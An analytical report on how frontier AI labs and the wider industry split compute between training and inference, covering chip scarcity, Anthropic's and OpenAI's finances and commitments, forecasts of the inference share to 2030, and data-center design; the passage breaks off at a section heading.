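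Prices are more direct evidence of scarcity. Epoch AI reported that the hourly cost of renting a GPU had risen about 30% by May 2026. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. If the maximum payment covered only Colossus 1's 300,000 H100-equivalents, the price would be $5.70 per chip-hour, about twice the top of the range Denain and Wu use. The true price is lower because the deal also includes part of Colossus 2.

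CoreWeave's average prices had also risen by May, even for the A100, a chip from 2020. In August, the company said that it had raised prices by about 25% in July and that its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out". Old chips normally get cheaper, so rising prices for them are a strong sign of scarcity, although CoreWeave has an interest in telling investors that demand is high.

The evidence was less clear by the end of the year. The Information reported that some Nvidia servers had gone unsold and rental rates were falling. Some large customers had already begun limiting their use of AI. Vickery and Sarracino cite Uber, which used up its annual budget for AI coding by April and then capped each engineer's spending at $1,500 a month per tool, and Microsoft, which canceled most of its internal licenses for Claude Code.

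CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier, and its signed future business reached about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also raised its forecast for the year. But its new contracts last about five years on average, so revenue can keep growing long after demand for short rentals weakens. A fall in rental rates would show up sooner in new, short contracts.

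Both kinds of evidence could be right. The summer shortage may have eased as new chips arrived, or it may have continued for large clusters of the newest chips while older or smaller systems became easy to rent. Servers can also go unsold because buyers have no powered building to put them in, which would reflect a shortage of data centers rather than a surplus of computing.

A shortage or surplus of chips doesn't show how compute divides between training and inference. Chips can be scarce even when processing users' tokens takes only a small share of them, because labs can always use more for experiments.

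## How frontier labs divide scarce compute and what it does to their finances

A lab can earn money now by using a chip to serve waiting customers, or it can use the chip for research that earns nothing now but may help produce a model that earns more later. Labs make this choice mostly in private, and their executives' statements about it give the fullest picture of OpenAI.

### Who gets the chips

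Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called dividing the company's chips "pain and suffering". He said in an October 2025 interview that senior leaders, including Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, the head of applications, divide the chips between research and products. Research leaders then divide their share among projects, and a small team handles the reshuffling.

A popular launch can disrupt a lab's planned division of compute. When demand for ChatGPT's new image generator surged in March 2025, OpenAI borrowed compute from research and slowed other features to keep it running, according to Altman.

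After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Altman published OpenAI's priorities for allocating compute over the following months. Paying ChatGPT users came first, then existing commitments to developers, then better service for free users, and finally new demand from developers. He said that OpenAI had room for about 30% more developer traffic and would roughly double its compute in five months. The list doesn't include research, so it shows how OpenAI rationed compute for serving users, but not how much of that compute it took from research.

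OpenAI has also dropped products, announcing in March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video app. Press reports gave scarce compute as one reason, but an outside estimate suggests the saving was modest. Sevilla and colleagues calculate that users made about 330 million videos with Sora 2 in its first months, at a compute cost of roughly $250 million, or about 6% of what they think OpenAI spent on inference while GPT-5 was its flagship. The calculation assumes ten-second videos and a price 20% above cost, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

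Amodei said in February 2026 that research at Anthropic gets whatever compute customers don't use. At Google and Meta, other businesses within the company also compete for chips. Google's cloud business took about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025.

Labs can also use serving chips for research when users are asleep. The only detailed figures come from DeepSeek, whose one-day statistics imply that an average of 18% of its peak serving capacity was free for other work. A lab with customers spread more evenly around the world would have less spare capacity.

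### Serving follows revenue, research comes first

Serving compute rises with revenue because every paid request needs chips, but it can rise much more slowly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while its cost of revenue grew only 135%, to $2.4 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*). The cost per dollar of revenue therefore fell from nearly 90 cents to 15. Cheaper inference and fuller use of the chips probably both contributed.

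The 85% margin reported for Anthropic is evidently what remains of each dollar of revenue after the 15 cents in cost of revenue. If that cost was all compute, serving took 27% of the company's compute and infrastructure expense for the half-year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) likewise puts serving at less than a third. The share would be higher if Anthropic records the cost of free users elsewhere. The $9.7 billion that Kahn gives as the computing cost of research and development must include salaries and other costs, because it exceeds Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion.

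By these figures, a dollar of serving compute brought in almost seven dollars of revenue. A lab couldn't keep earning that return by moving all its chips to serving, because capacity beyond demand earns nothing. Its current models also lose their appeal quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Without those models, revenue would have fallen by less than 80%, because many customers would have kept using the older ones. But some would have left for rivals' new models.

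Labs have to pay for research before it produces revenue, and when a lab grows quickly, the two amounts are very different. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You traces Anthropic's compute spending from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's grew about threefold a year. The models that earned Anthropic money that summer were developed on research budgets a fraction the size of the current one, which will need correspondingly larger sales to cover it.

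Anthropic's prospectus also contains an argument for favoring research. Mowshowitz (2026), an outside commentator, reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic states in the amended version that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration from AI. If a chip used for research now produces more progress than it used to, a lab should be willing to give up more sales to use it that way.

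### Whether GPT-5 repaid its development

Altman and Amodei have both argued that each model earns back what it cost to develop, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs much more. Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5. They counted all of OpenAI's revenue from the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, because the company doesn't report revenue by model.

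| August 7 to December 11, 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion |
| Inference compute and related equipment | $4.3 billion |
| Staff who run and sell the models | $1.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing, without free users' compute | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Result before research and development | −$0.1 billion |

The revenue estimate comes from two public statements. OpenAI first earned $1 billion in a single month in July and ended the year at an annual rate of over $20 billion, which gives an average of about $1.5 billion a month in between. The inference estimate starts from a reported gross margin of 33% for the year, which implies $8.8 billion in inference costs, and assigns part of that to these four months in proportion to revenue. The staff estimate assumes that 40% of pay and stock awards went to running the models.

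After subtracting only the cost of inference, OpenAI's gross profit was about $2 billion, or 30% of revenue (90% interval: 25% to 45%). After the other operating costs, the median margin is −5% (interval: −30% to 10%). The gross profit covered about 40% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. At the same margin and the sales it had reached by the end of the year, OpenAI would have needed about six more months to earn the rest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

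Several of the choices behind this result are open to objection:

- **Microsoft's share.** OpenAI owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $1.2 billion. Accounting rules would normally count that as a cost of revenue, which would cut the gross profit to under $1 billion. Sevilla and colleagues leave it out because it divides profit between two companies and isn't a cost of running AI models.
- **Free users.** They used 40–50% of the inference compute. Treating that as a marketing expense would nearly double the gross profit, to just under $4 billion, though OpenAI would still have had to pay it.
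- **The research bill.** The $5 billion comes from an estimate of $15 billion for the year. OpenAI's audited accounts later put research and development at $19.2 billion, and scaling up in proportion gives $6.4 billion.
- **The end date.** Sevilla and colleagues stop at GPT-5.2 because it appears to have a new base model. If GPT-5.2 relied heavily on the research behind GPT-5, some of its profit should count toward repaying that research.

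The first and third objections make GPT-5 look worse, and the other two make it look better. The first three don't change the conclusion that four months of sales fell short, because repaying $5 billion from $6 billion of revenue takes a gross margin of 83%. The fourth matters more, because a lab that keeps reusing its research can show a loss on every model under this method and still earn a return. Sevilla and colleagues accept this point and don't call GPT-5 a bad investment.

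Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026 was about 85%. At that margin, GPT-5 would have earned back its development cost. Anthropic's revenue in those six months exceeded its cost of revenue by roughly $13.9 billion, more than the $9.7 billion it spent on research and development, much of which went to models it had not yet released. So the executives' claim was probably wrong for GPT-5 and right for Anthropic's models less than a year later, unless the cost of serving Anthropic's free users is very large and is not included in cost of revenue.

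### Revenue per dollar of compute

Forlini (2026) notes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the prospectus treats revenue per dollar of compute as a number to improve. The ratio rose for most of the past two years and then fell. In the last column, the values for the second and third quarters come from Sacra, and the rest are derived from the quarterly figures.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
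|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 0.58 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

The change looks sharper at the margin. Each additional dollar of compute came with $3.15 of additional revenue between the first and second quarters, and $1.25 between the second and third.

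Anthropic blames the price of chips. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. If the premium was about 50%, it would explain the ratio's whole fall from 2.08 to 1.72, assuming the second quarter had little such compute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contractual discounts also took about $600 million off revenue. Without them the ratio would have been 1.78, so they account for a sixth of the fall.

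The short-term compute also helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares also contributed. Without that charge and stock-based pay, the operating margin fell only from 19% to 15%.

Anthropic seems to have paid a premium for short-term chips to avoid the squeeze on research that Amodei described in February. At 15 cents per dollar of revenue, serving would have cost Anthropic about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, half of what it paid for short-term capacity. Unless serving costs jumped, at least half of that capacity was for research or replaced chips that research had given up to customers. This is an inference from the totals, since the company hasn't published how it used the short-term chips.

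The ratio is easy to misread as a profit margin. It includes research compute, and it can be broken into two parts:

revenue per dollar of compute = inference share ÷ serving cost per dollar of revenue

For the first half of 2026, the ratio was 0.27 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.8. A lab can raise it by serving more cheaply, charging more, or doing less research. If Anthropic had halved its research compute in those six months and kept the same sales, the ratio would have been almost 2.9, but later models would presumably have been worse. A fall can mean that customers are paying less for each unit of compute, or that the lab is investing more in research for future models.

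With better disclosure, readers could tell these explanations apart. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that the prospectus omits the number of tokens served, the revenue and cost per token, and how much contracted capacity has been delivered or is in use. They want US regulators to require such figures, just as they already require oil companies to report output and production costs.

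### Buying capacity years ahead

Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which has to start paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it has sold any seats. The timing helped Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue grew 144% and compute costs grew only 64%, but in the third quarter compute costs grew 77% and revenue grew 47%.

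The sums are now much larger. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in the amended filing of November 2, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. By Sacra's account, they fall due as follows:

| Period | Commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion |

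The payments in the first row slightly exceed Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of these payments, the company would need about $120 billion of revenue in those twelve months. Sacra estimates that sales were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, so reaching $120 billion would require rapid growth, but slower than Anthropic has been achieving. From late 2027 the payments average about $116 billion a year. At the end of September, Anthropic could draw on $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and credit, enough to cover the first year's payments twice but not the following two years' payments.

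Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments than the company has. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue it had yet to earn, under 2% of its own commitments. The company has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

Anthropic could end up paying more or less than the $895.4 billion it has committed. That figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). It also includes $213.8 billion that is conditional or can be terminated, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Only $4.3 billion of this $213.8 billion is due by September 2027, so it gives Anthropic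 little room to cut its bill in the coming year.

Anthropic wants more long contracts because they are cheaper. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide buildings and power, and Anthropic will lease the equipment. It has signed $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip designer Broadcom. These leases will make the ratio of revenue to compute harder to compare over time. Anthropic used to record the cost of cloud services as they became available, but accounting rules treat the leases more like purchased equipment and spread the cost over several years.

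### What happens if demand falls

Being able to move chips between serving and research helps a lab avoid wasting capacity, but does much less to protect its cash. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 30% lower, with serving costs still at 15 cents per dollar of revenue, it would have lost $5.1 billion of revenue and freed about $0.8 billion of serving compute. Research could have used those chips, but Anthropic would still have paid the same amount for them.

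For OpenAI in late 2025, the chips freed by losing customers would have offset a larger share of the lost revenue. Inference cost about 67 cents per dollar of revenue, so each dollar of lost sales would have freed about 67 cents' worth of chips. As serving customers becomes more profitable, a lab recovers less of each lost dollar by reassigning chips.

Chips seem fairly easy to reassign. DeepSeek moves them between serving and research every night. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, most of the reinforcement-learning capacity this freed went to other models within a week. Anthropic has built software that places its workloads on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini, although that concerns the type of chip, not the switch between serving and research. The growth of reinforcement learning should also make reassignment easier,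 because servers set up for customers can generate rollouts. Large pretraining runs are less flexible, since they need thousands of closely connected chips at once.

To save money, a lab has to end contracts or find someone else to pay. Anthropic can end its two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors reads the agreements as allowing notice from January 2027 on the first and from March on the second. Part of the premium for short-term capacity therefore pays for the right to leave. But SpaceX can also end the agreements, and it could do so before the long-term capacity meant to replace its chips has arrived.

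A lab with more compute than it needs can also rent out the excess to competitors. SpaceX's AI division, xAI, competes with Anthropic and earns money by renting data centers to it. This works while other labs are short of chips. If demand fell across the industry, rental prices would fall just as every lab was trying to rent out spare capacity.

Meta has a use for spare compute that Anthropic lacks. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that if advanced AI took longer than expected, Meta could use the extra compute for recommendations and advertising, which could profitably use far more than they were getting. In the worst case, he said, Meta would slow new construction until it needed the capacity it had already built. Meta has an interest in reassuring shareholders, but its advertising revenue doesn't depend on people paying for a chatbot.

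### OpenAI's $856 billion plan

OpenAI is planning on a similar scale. In February 2026 it told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, a July presentation puts spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 through 2030. Some of the 43% increase may come from including infrastructure, since the February figure was for compute alone.

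Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of the cash it would use by 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Spending can rise while cash use falls because partners finance much of the construction. The near-term forecast has since worsened. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to use $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Those two years would account for 31% of the $278 billion forecast in July, if that total still held.

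OpenAI's plan assumes that its revenue will grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grows at a steady rate, it will total about $760 billion over the five years, or 89 cents per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic earned $1.72 per dollar of compute in its weaker quarter. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's spending total may include facilities that will last well beyond 2030.

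The reported figures don't divide the $856 billion between serving and research, and the revenue forecast isn't enough to work out the split. If serving costs 67 cents per dollar of revenue, as it did during GPT-5's tenure, it would take about $507 billion and leave $349 billion for research. At Anthropic's 15 cents, it would take $114 billion and leave $742 billion. Most of the spending would rise and fall with sales in the first case, while in the second about 87% of it would be a bet on future models.

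## Forecasts of the inference share to 2030

OpenAI's spending plan leaves the division between serving and research open, but several firms have forecast that division for the industry as a whole. All their forecasts come down to two growth rates:

next year's ratio of serving to research = this year's ratio × serving's growth factor ÷ research's growth factor

If the split starts even, and serving compute grows fourfold a year while research compute grows threefold, the ratio of serving to research compute rises by a third each year. The inference share then reaches 57% after one year and 81% after five. If research compute also grew fourfold, the share would stay at 50%, although serving compute would be about 1,000 times larger after five years. Even a small difference in growth rates adds up. If serving compute grew 3.3-fold a year and research compute threefold, the inference share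 would reach 62% after five years.

The same formula can test whether a forecast is plausible. The consulting firm Deloitte forecasts that inference will rise from half of all AI compute in 2025 to two-thirds in 2026, which would double the ratio of inference to training in one year. By Deloitte's figures, the previous doubling took two years. If the world's compute triples in 2026, inference compute would have to quadruple while training compute only doubled.

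### What each forecast counts

McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* estimates that inference accounted for 20.9 gigawatts of the world's data-center power demand in 2025 and training for 23.1, which gives inference 47% of the AI total. It forecasts 93.3 gigawatts for inference and 62.2 for training in 2030, which would raise inference's share to 60%. McKinsey writes that inference will overtake training "by 2030", but at its growth rates of 35% a year for inference and 22% for training, the two would be equal in 2026, at about 28 gigawatts each. The Chinese outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) presents the same figures as shares of computing power, though a gigawatt of inference chips may do a different amount of computing from a gigawatt of training chips.

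The full article, McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*, also raises the possibility that more efficient chips, smaller models and slow grid connections could reduce inference growth to 4–7% a year. If training still grew as forecast, inference's share would fall to about 30% by 2030. A fall that large is unlikely because slow grid connections would hold back training too, but the range around 60% is clearly wide.

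Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) counts spending on managed AI services. Inference accounted for $23.1 billion, or 59%, of this spending in 2025, and Futurum expects it to reach $106.8 billion, or 72%, in 2030. Futurum's growth rates, 36% a year for inference and 21% for training, are almost the same as McKinsey's. The two forecasts for 2030 differ mainly because they start from different estimates of the 2025 split. Applying Futurum's growth rates to McKinsey's 2025 split gives an inference share of 62% in 2030, only two points above McKinsey's own forecast.

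Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on rented cloud infrastructure designed for AI will be $23.3 billion for inference and $19 billion for training in 2026, which makes inference 55% of the total. It forecasts that inference's share will be 59% in 2027. These figures must leave out much of the frontier labs' compute, because Gartner puts the whole market at $21.5 billion in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone reportedly spent about $23 billion on compute that year. The customers in this market are probably mostly companies that build products with AI, and most of those have less reason than the labs to train large models.

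Two other firms expect inference to take the lead later. The property company JLL estimates in its *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* (2026) that training drove most AI demand in 2025 and that inference could overtake it in 2027. It adds that growth in inference depends on people quickly adopting applications that are not yet widespread.

ABI Research's *Cloud AI Inference Workload Capacity Consumption to Surpass Training by 2033* gives the latest date for inference to overtake training. It forecasts 46 gigawatts for inference and 36 for training in 2035, an inference share of 56%. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular use, makes up 21 of the 36 gigawatts, so inference would be far ahead if fine-tuning were excluded.

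ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) also starts from a very low base, putting inference at 2 gigawatts in 2026, a tenth of McKinsey's figure for 2025. The firm seems to count only cloud capacity sold to outside customers, since its chart is titled *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026). Even so, 2 gigawatts looks low, because CoreWeave alone had over 1 gigawatt of active power in May 2026, and its customers used more than half of their compute for inference. The 2033 date therefore doesn't indicate when inference will overtake training at the frontier labs or in the services that Google and Meta run for themselves.

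*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects how a single leading lab, modeled on OpenAI, will divide its compute. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Between 2024 and the end of 2027, training runs fall from 40% of the lab's compute to 20%, and serving falls from 33% to 13%. Those shares go mostly to experiments, which rise from 4% to 35%. Serving compute still grows more than 20-fold because the lab's total compute grows 60-fold. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

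Some forecasters cite a projection from *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, that training's share of compute will fall from 90% in 2024 to 70% in 2028. *GATE* is a poor source for a single forecast because its results depend on assumptions that users choose, such as how much compute it would take to automate all work. It also calculates what an ideal planner would do to maximize people's consumption over time, and leaves out competition between labs. Its 2024 figure would leave 10% for inference, well below the quarter or so that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI that year.

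| Forecast | What it counts | Earlier inference share | Later inference share | When inference overtakes training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | All AI compute, unit not given | 50% in 2025 | 67% in 2026 | 2025–2026 |
| McKinsey | Data-center power | 47% in 2025 | 60% in 2030 | 2026, by its growth rates |
| Futurum Group | Spending on managed AI services | 59% in 2025 | 72% in 2030 | 2024–2025 |
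| Gartner | Spending on rented AI infrastructure | 55% in 2026 | 59% in 2027 | 2026 |
| JLL | AI demand in data centers | Under 50% in 2025 | Over 50% after the crossing | 2027 |
| ABI Research | Cloud power, probably for outside customers | Under 50% in 2026 | 56% in 2035 | By 2033 |
| Dean | One leading lab's compute | 33% in 2024 | 13% in late 2027 | Not by the end of 2027 |
| *GATE*, as cited | Best use of compute in an economic model | 10% in 2024 | 30% in 2028 | After 2028 |

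### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

Deloitte's forecast is the most widely repeated of these and the least supported. It puts inference at a third of all compute in 2023, half in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026, but shows no calculation. Its only reference is the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an opinion article by Rodrigo Liang, the chief executive of SambaNova. Deloitte lists SambaNova among the makers of chips designed for inference.

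Liang wrote in January 2025 that training had outweighed inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023. He described an "emerging consensus" that the two would be roughly equal in 2025 and that inference would then lead by a growing margin. Liang cites no study and gives no number for 2026, so the two-thirds figure is Deloitte's own addition, perhaps chosen because it reverses the 2023 ratio. The "half in 2025" figure was also a forecast, since Liang was writing at the start of that year.

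The article contains other careless numerical errors. It gives New York City's electricity use as 55 terawatt-hours a year and about 10,000 gigawatt-hours a day, but the daily figure is 66 times what the yearly figure implies. Liang also wrote about "workloads", which Deloitte changed to "compute". Earlier writers had similarly reported Amazon's estimate of customers' costs as a share of computation.

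Later writers began to report forecast shares as fact. *The Inversion*, from thesythesis.ai, still presents two-thirds as a projection, but says that inference "had reached half" by the middle of 2025. Briefly's *CES 2026* (2026) attributes both numbers to "industry estimates", which implies several independent sources. TinyFish reports that inference consumed a third of AI compute in 2023 and adds, "Now it's two-thirds." The investment firm Activant's claim that inference had grown from one-third to two-thirds of compute probably also comes from Deloitte, because both numbers match.

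### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Even the forecasts for 2025 are hard to check, because nobody has measured the worldwide split between training and inference. McKinsey's and Futurum Group's figures for the inference share that year differ by 11 percentage points, almost as much as each firm expects the share to rise by 2030.

Liang predicted that training and inference would have roughly equal shares in 2025. Compared with the labs' spending, the predicted inference share was about right for OpenAI if Epoch AI's estimate of an even split is correct, but too high if OpenAI's accounts are more accurate. It was also too high for Anthropic, where Epoch AI estimates an inference share of 40%.

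The date of Deloitte's forecast, a two-thirds inference share in 2026, has also nearly passed, and no direct evidence from that year shows a share that high. CoreWeave reported only "over 50%" for its customers, and Anthropic's accounts imply about 27% for the first half of the year. Neither figure is global, so Deloitte could still be right, but only if the inference share outside the frontier labs is very high.

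In October 2025, Gartner (2025) expected inference to take $20.6 billion in 2026, or 55% of the total, and over 65% in 2029. By August 2026, it had raised its 2026 figure for inference by 13% and its figure for training by nearly as much, so the share stayed at 55%. CIO Dive reported that Gartner expected a total of $18.3 billion for 2025, but Gartner now gives $21.5 billion, so it underestimated how fast the market would grow. Its forecast of the split remains untested, because the 2026 figures were still forecasts in August.

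The overview in the August press release also mistakenly gives 55% as the growth in inference spending in 2026, when 55% is inference's share of the total. The whole market is growing by 96%, so inference's share would fall if spending on it grew by only 55%.

Dean forecast 2025 revenue of $14 billion for OpenAI, close to the $13.1 billion in the audited accounts. The forecast of $16 billion for compute spending was even closer to the reported $16.3 billion, but the part of the forecast that divides compute among its uses assumes only $12.5 billion. Dean expected serving to take 30% of compute, which agrees with the lowest readings of OpenAI's accounts but not with Epoch AI's even split. Dean's 28% for 2026 is close to Anthropic's 27%, but Dean was forecasting OpenAI's share.

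According to Briefly, a speaker at the CES technology show in January 2026 predicted that 80% of AI spending would go to inference and 20% to training. The forecast cannot be checked because the speaker gave no date beyond "in the future".

### The case that research keeps pace

The consultants and market researchers all expect inference to grow faster than training. Epoch AI's simple model of the best split doesn't support this assumption, because higher demand raises both budgets in the same proportion.

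Anthropic's cost of revenue grew 2.35-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If that cost was all serving compute, and compute spending did not fall during 2025, research compute grew at least 3.4-fold and the inference share fell from at least 35% to 27%.

Reinforcement learning is one reason to expect research compute to keep growing. Dean forecasts that post-training will rise from 40% of the compute for training runs in 2024 to 95% at the end of 2027. Much of that compute would generate rollouts, which is a form of inference, so a forecaster who includes internal inference could report a rising inference share even if one who counts only serving reports no change.

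Automated research could have a larger effect. In Dean's scenario, running the AI researchers takes only 6% of the lab's compute by the end of 2027, up from 1% in 2024. But once research labor is abundant, progress depends on how many experiments the lab can run, so experiments take 35%. The lab also delays releasing its best models because they are so useful internally. This part of the argument depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. If agents mostly save researchers' time on routine work, the lab may need far less compute for experiments.

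Pretraining runs could also grow much larger. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that chip makers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 20 million to 400 million) for a single training run by 2030, after setting aside chips for other labs and for serving. The 100 million figure is six times the number operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs after GPT-5, once it had learned to scale up post-training productively.

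To keep research's share from falling, experiments would have to grow as well as final runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs account for only 10–23% of research compute spending, so doubling them would raise the total by at most 23% if everything else stayed the same.

Training budgets might also be much larger than some firms forecast. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that spending on AI training could reach $658 billion by 2032, according to Structured Retail Products. Futurum Group forecasts $42 billion for 2030. Two years of growth cannot explain a 16-fold difference, so the firms must be counting very different things.

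### The case for a steady rise in serving

Demand is the main reason to expect serving's share to rise. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of the institute found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. At recent growth rates, serving's share of the world's chips would double about every eleven months. The frontier labs' serving alone used roughly 12% of those chips at the end of 2025, so at that pace it would need all of them in less than three years. Before then, growth must slow or users must switch to smaller models, and Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users to switch. The trend therefore supports a rising share, but it can't be used to predict where that share will level off.

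Pretraining may also bring smaller gains than it used to. Deloitte argues that suitable training data is running out and that ten times more of it might produce only a slightly better model. Bain's *AI Data Center Forecast* (2026) calls inference the "center of gravity" and reports that the largest cloud companies have become more selective about new data centers, particularly for training. However, Bain gives no inference share, and a company can be selective about sites and still spend more on research.

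Outside the labs, a business that uses someone else's model needs inference every day and may never train anything. As more businesses put AI into their products, worldwide inference can grow even if the labs' own split stays the same. Based on ABI Research's forecast, many businesses may also fine-tune models, which would offset some of this effect.

Inference's share of the world's compute also depends on who owns or rents the chips, so it can fall even while inference's share of the labs' compute rises. Suppose the labs use 38% of the world's compute and devote 40% of it to inference, while everyone else devotes 70%. The worldwide share is then 59%. If the labs' part of the world's compute grows to 70%, the worldwide share falls to 57%, even if inference rises to 50% at the labs and 75% elsewhere. Such growth is plausible, since Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year, according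 to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, while the world's computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold.

### The assumption behind the disagreement

For the labs, the two cases differ mainly over how much extra research compute will be worth once a lab's models sell well. Those who expect inference's share to rise treat research more like a fixed cost, because a lab develops a model once but needs more chips as customers use it more. Others expect research to keep pace because they assume extra research compute will still be worth its cost, either because a slightly better model wins many more customers or because AI makes research more productive.

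The labs' budgets will show which assumption is right. If a lab's revenue triples in a year and its serving cost per dollar of revenue falls by a quarter, its spending on serving grows 2.25-fold. The inference share then rises only if spending on research compute grows by less than that. Anthropic's research compute spending grew by more than that in the year to mid-2026, but one year of exceptional growth at one company is weak evidence for 2030.

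## What inference demand changes in data-center design, siting and power

Data-center owners have to choose a site's location, network and power supply years before they know how much of its computing will go to training and how much to inference. A data center takes two or three years to build, and a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives these figures in an account of the International Energy Agency (IEA) outlook from November 2026. A site planned now that needs a new line might therefore open between 2030 and 2032.

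### Networks and failures

Pretraining makes tens of thousands of chips work as a single machine. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how each chip works through its own part of a batch of text, then all the chips combine their results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. No chip can start the next step until all of them have finished. If a model has 100 billion parameters and the correction to each one takes two bytes, every copy has 200 gigabytes of corrections to combine at each step. The network therefore has to be fast across the whole cluster.

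Inference needs fast links only among the chips that hold one copy of the model. The copies don't depend on each other, so an ordinary network can connect them, as Yicai (第一财经) explains. Traffic to users is tiny, since a 3,200-token answer is about 13 kilobytes.

One copy of a model can still occupy many chips. DeepSeek spread V3 over 144 chips for decode, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its Ascend chips into one unit. Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow report that each Ascend chip generated over 1,920 tokens a second in decode when serving DeepSeek-R1, while DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 1,850. The two services may have handled prompts of different lengths, but the similar speeds suggest that a company can run a competitive inference service without knowing how to connect tens of thousands of chips. A serving site with 100,000 chips could consist of about 260 separate 384-chip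 units.

Training and inference also fail differently. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, during pretraining so that one failed component doesn't destroy all of the run's work so far, a risk Deloitte warns about. If a run on 6,144 chips, the number Reflection used for Beam, saved a checkpoint every half hour, a failure would on average waste 15 minutes of work, or about 1,500 chip-hours. That is 0.05% of Beam's pretraining. The total loss would be large only if failures were frequent or restarts were slow.

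When a server fails during inference, another copy of the model can take over its requests if that copy has spare capacity. To survive losing a whole site, a service with two equal sites can use only half of each site's capacity. With five sites it can use 80%, and with ten it can use 90%. Spreading a service over more sites therefore reduces the number of spare chips it needs. A training site needs fewer spare chips and backup generators, because an outage delays the next model but doesn't cut off customers.

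### Distance from users

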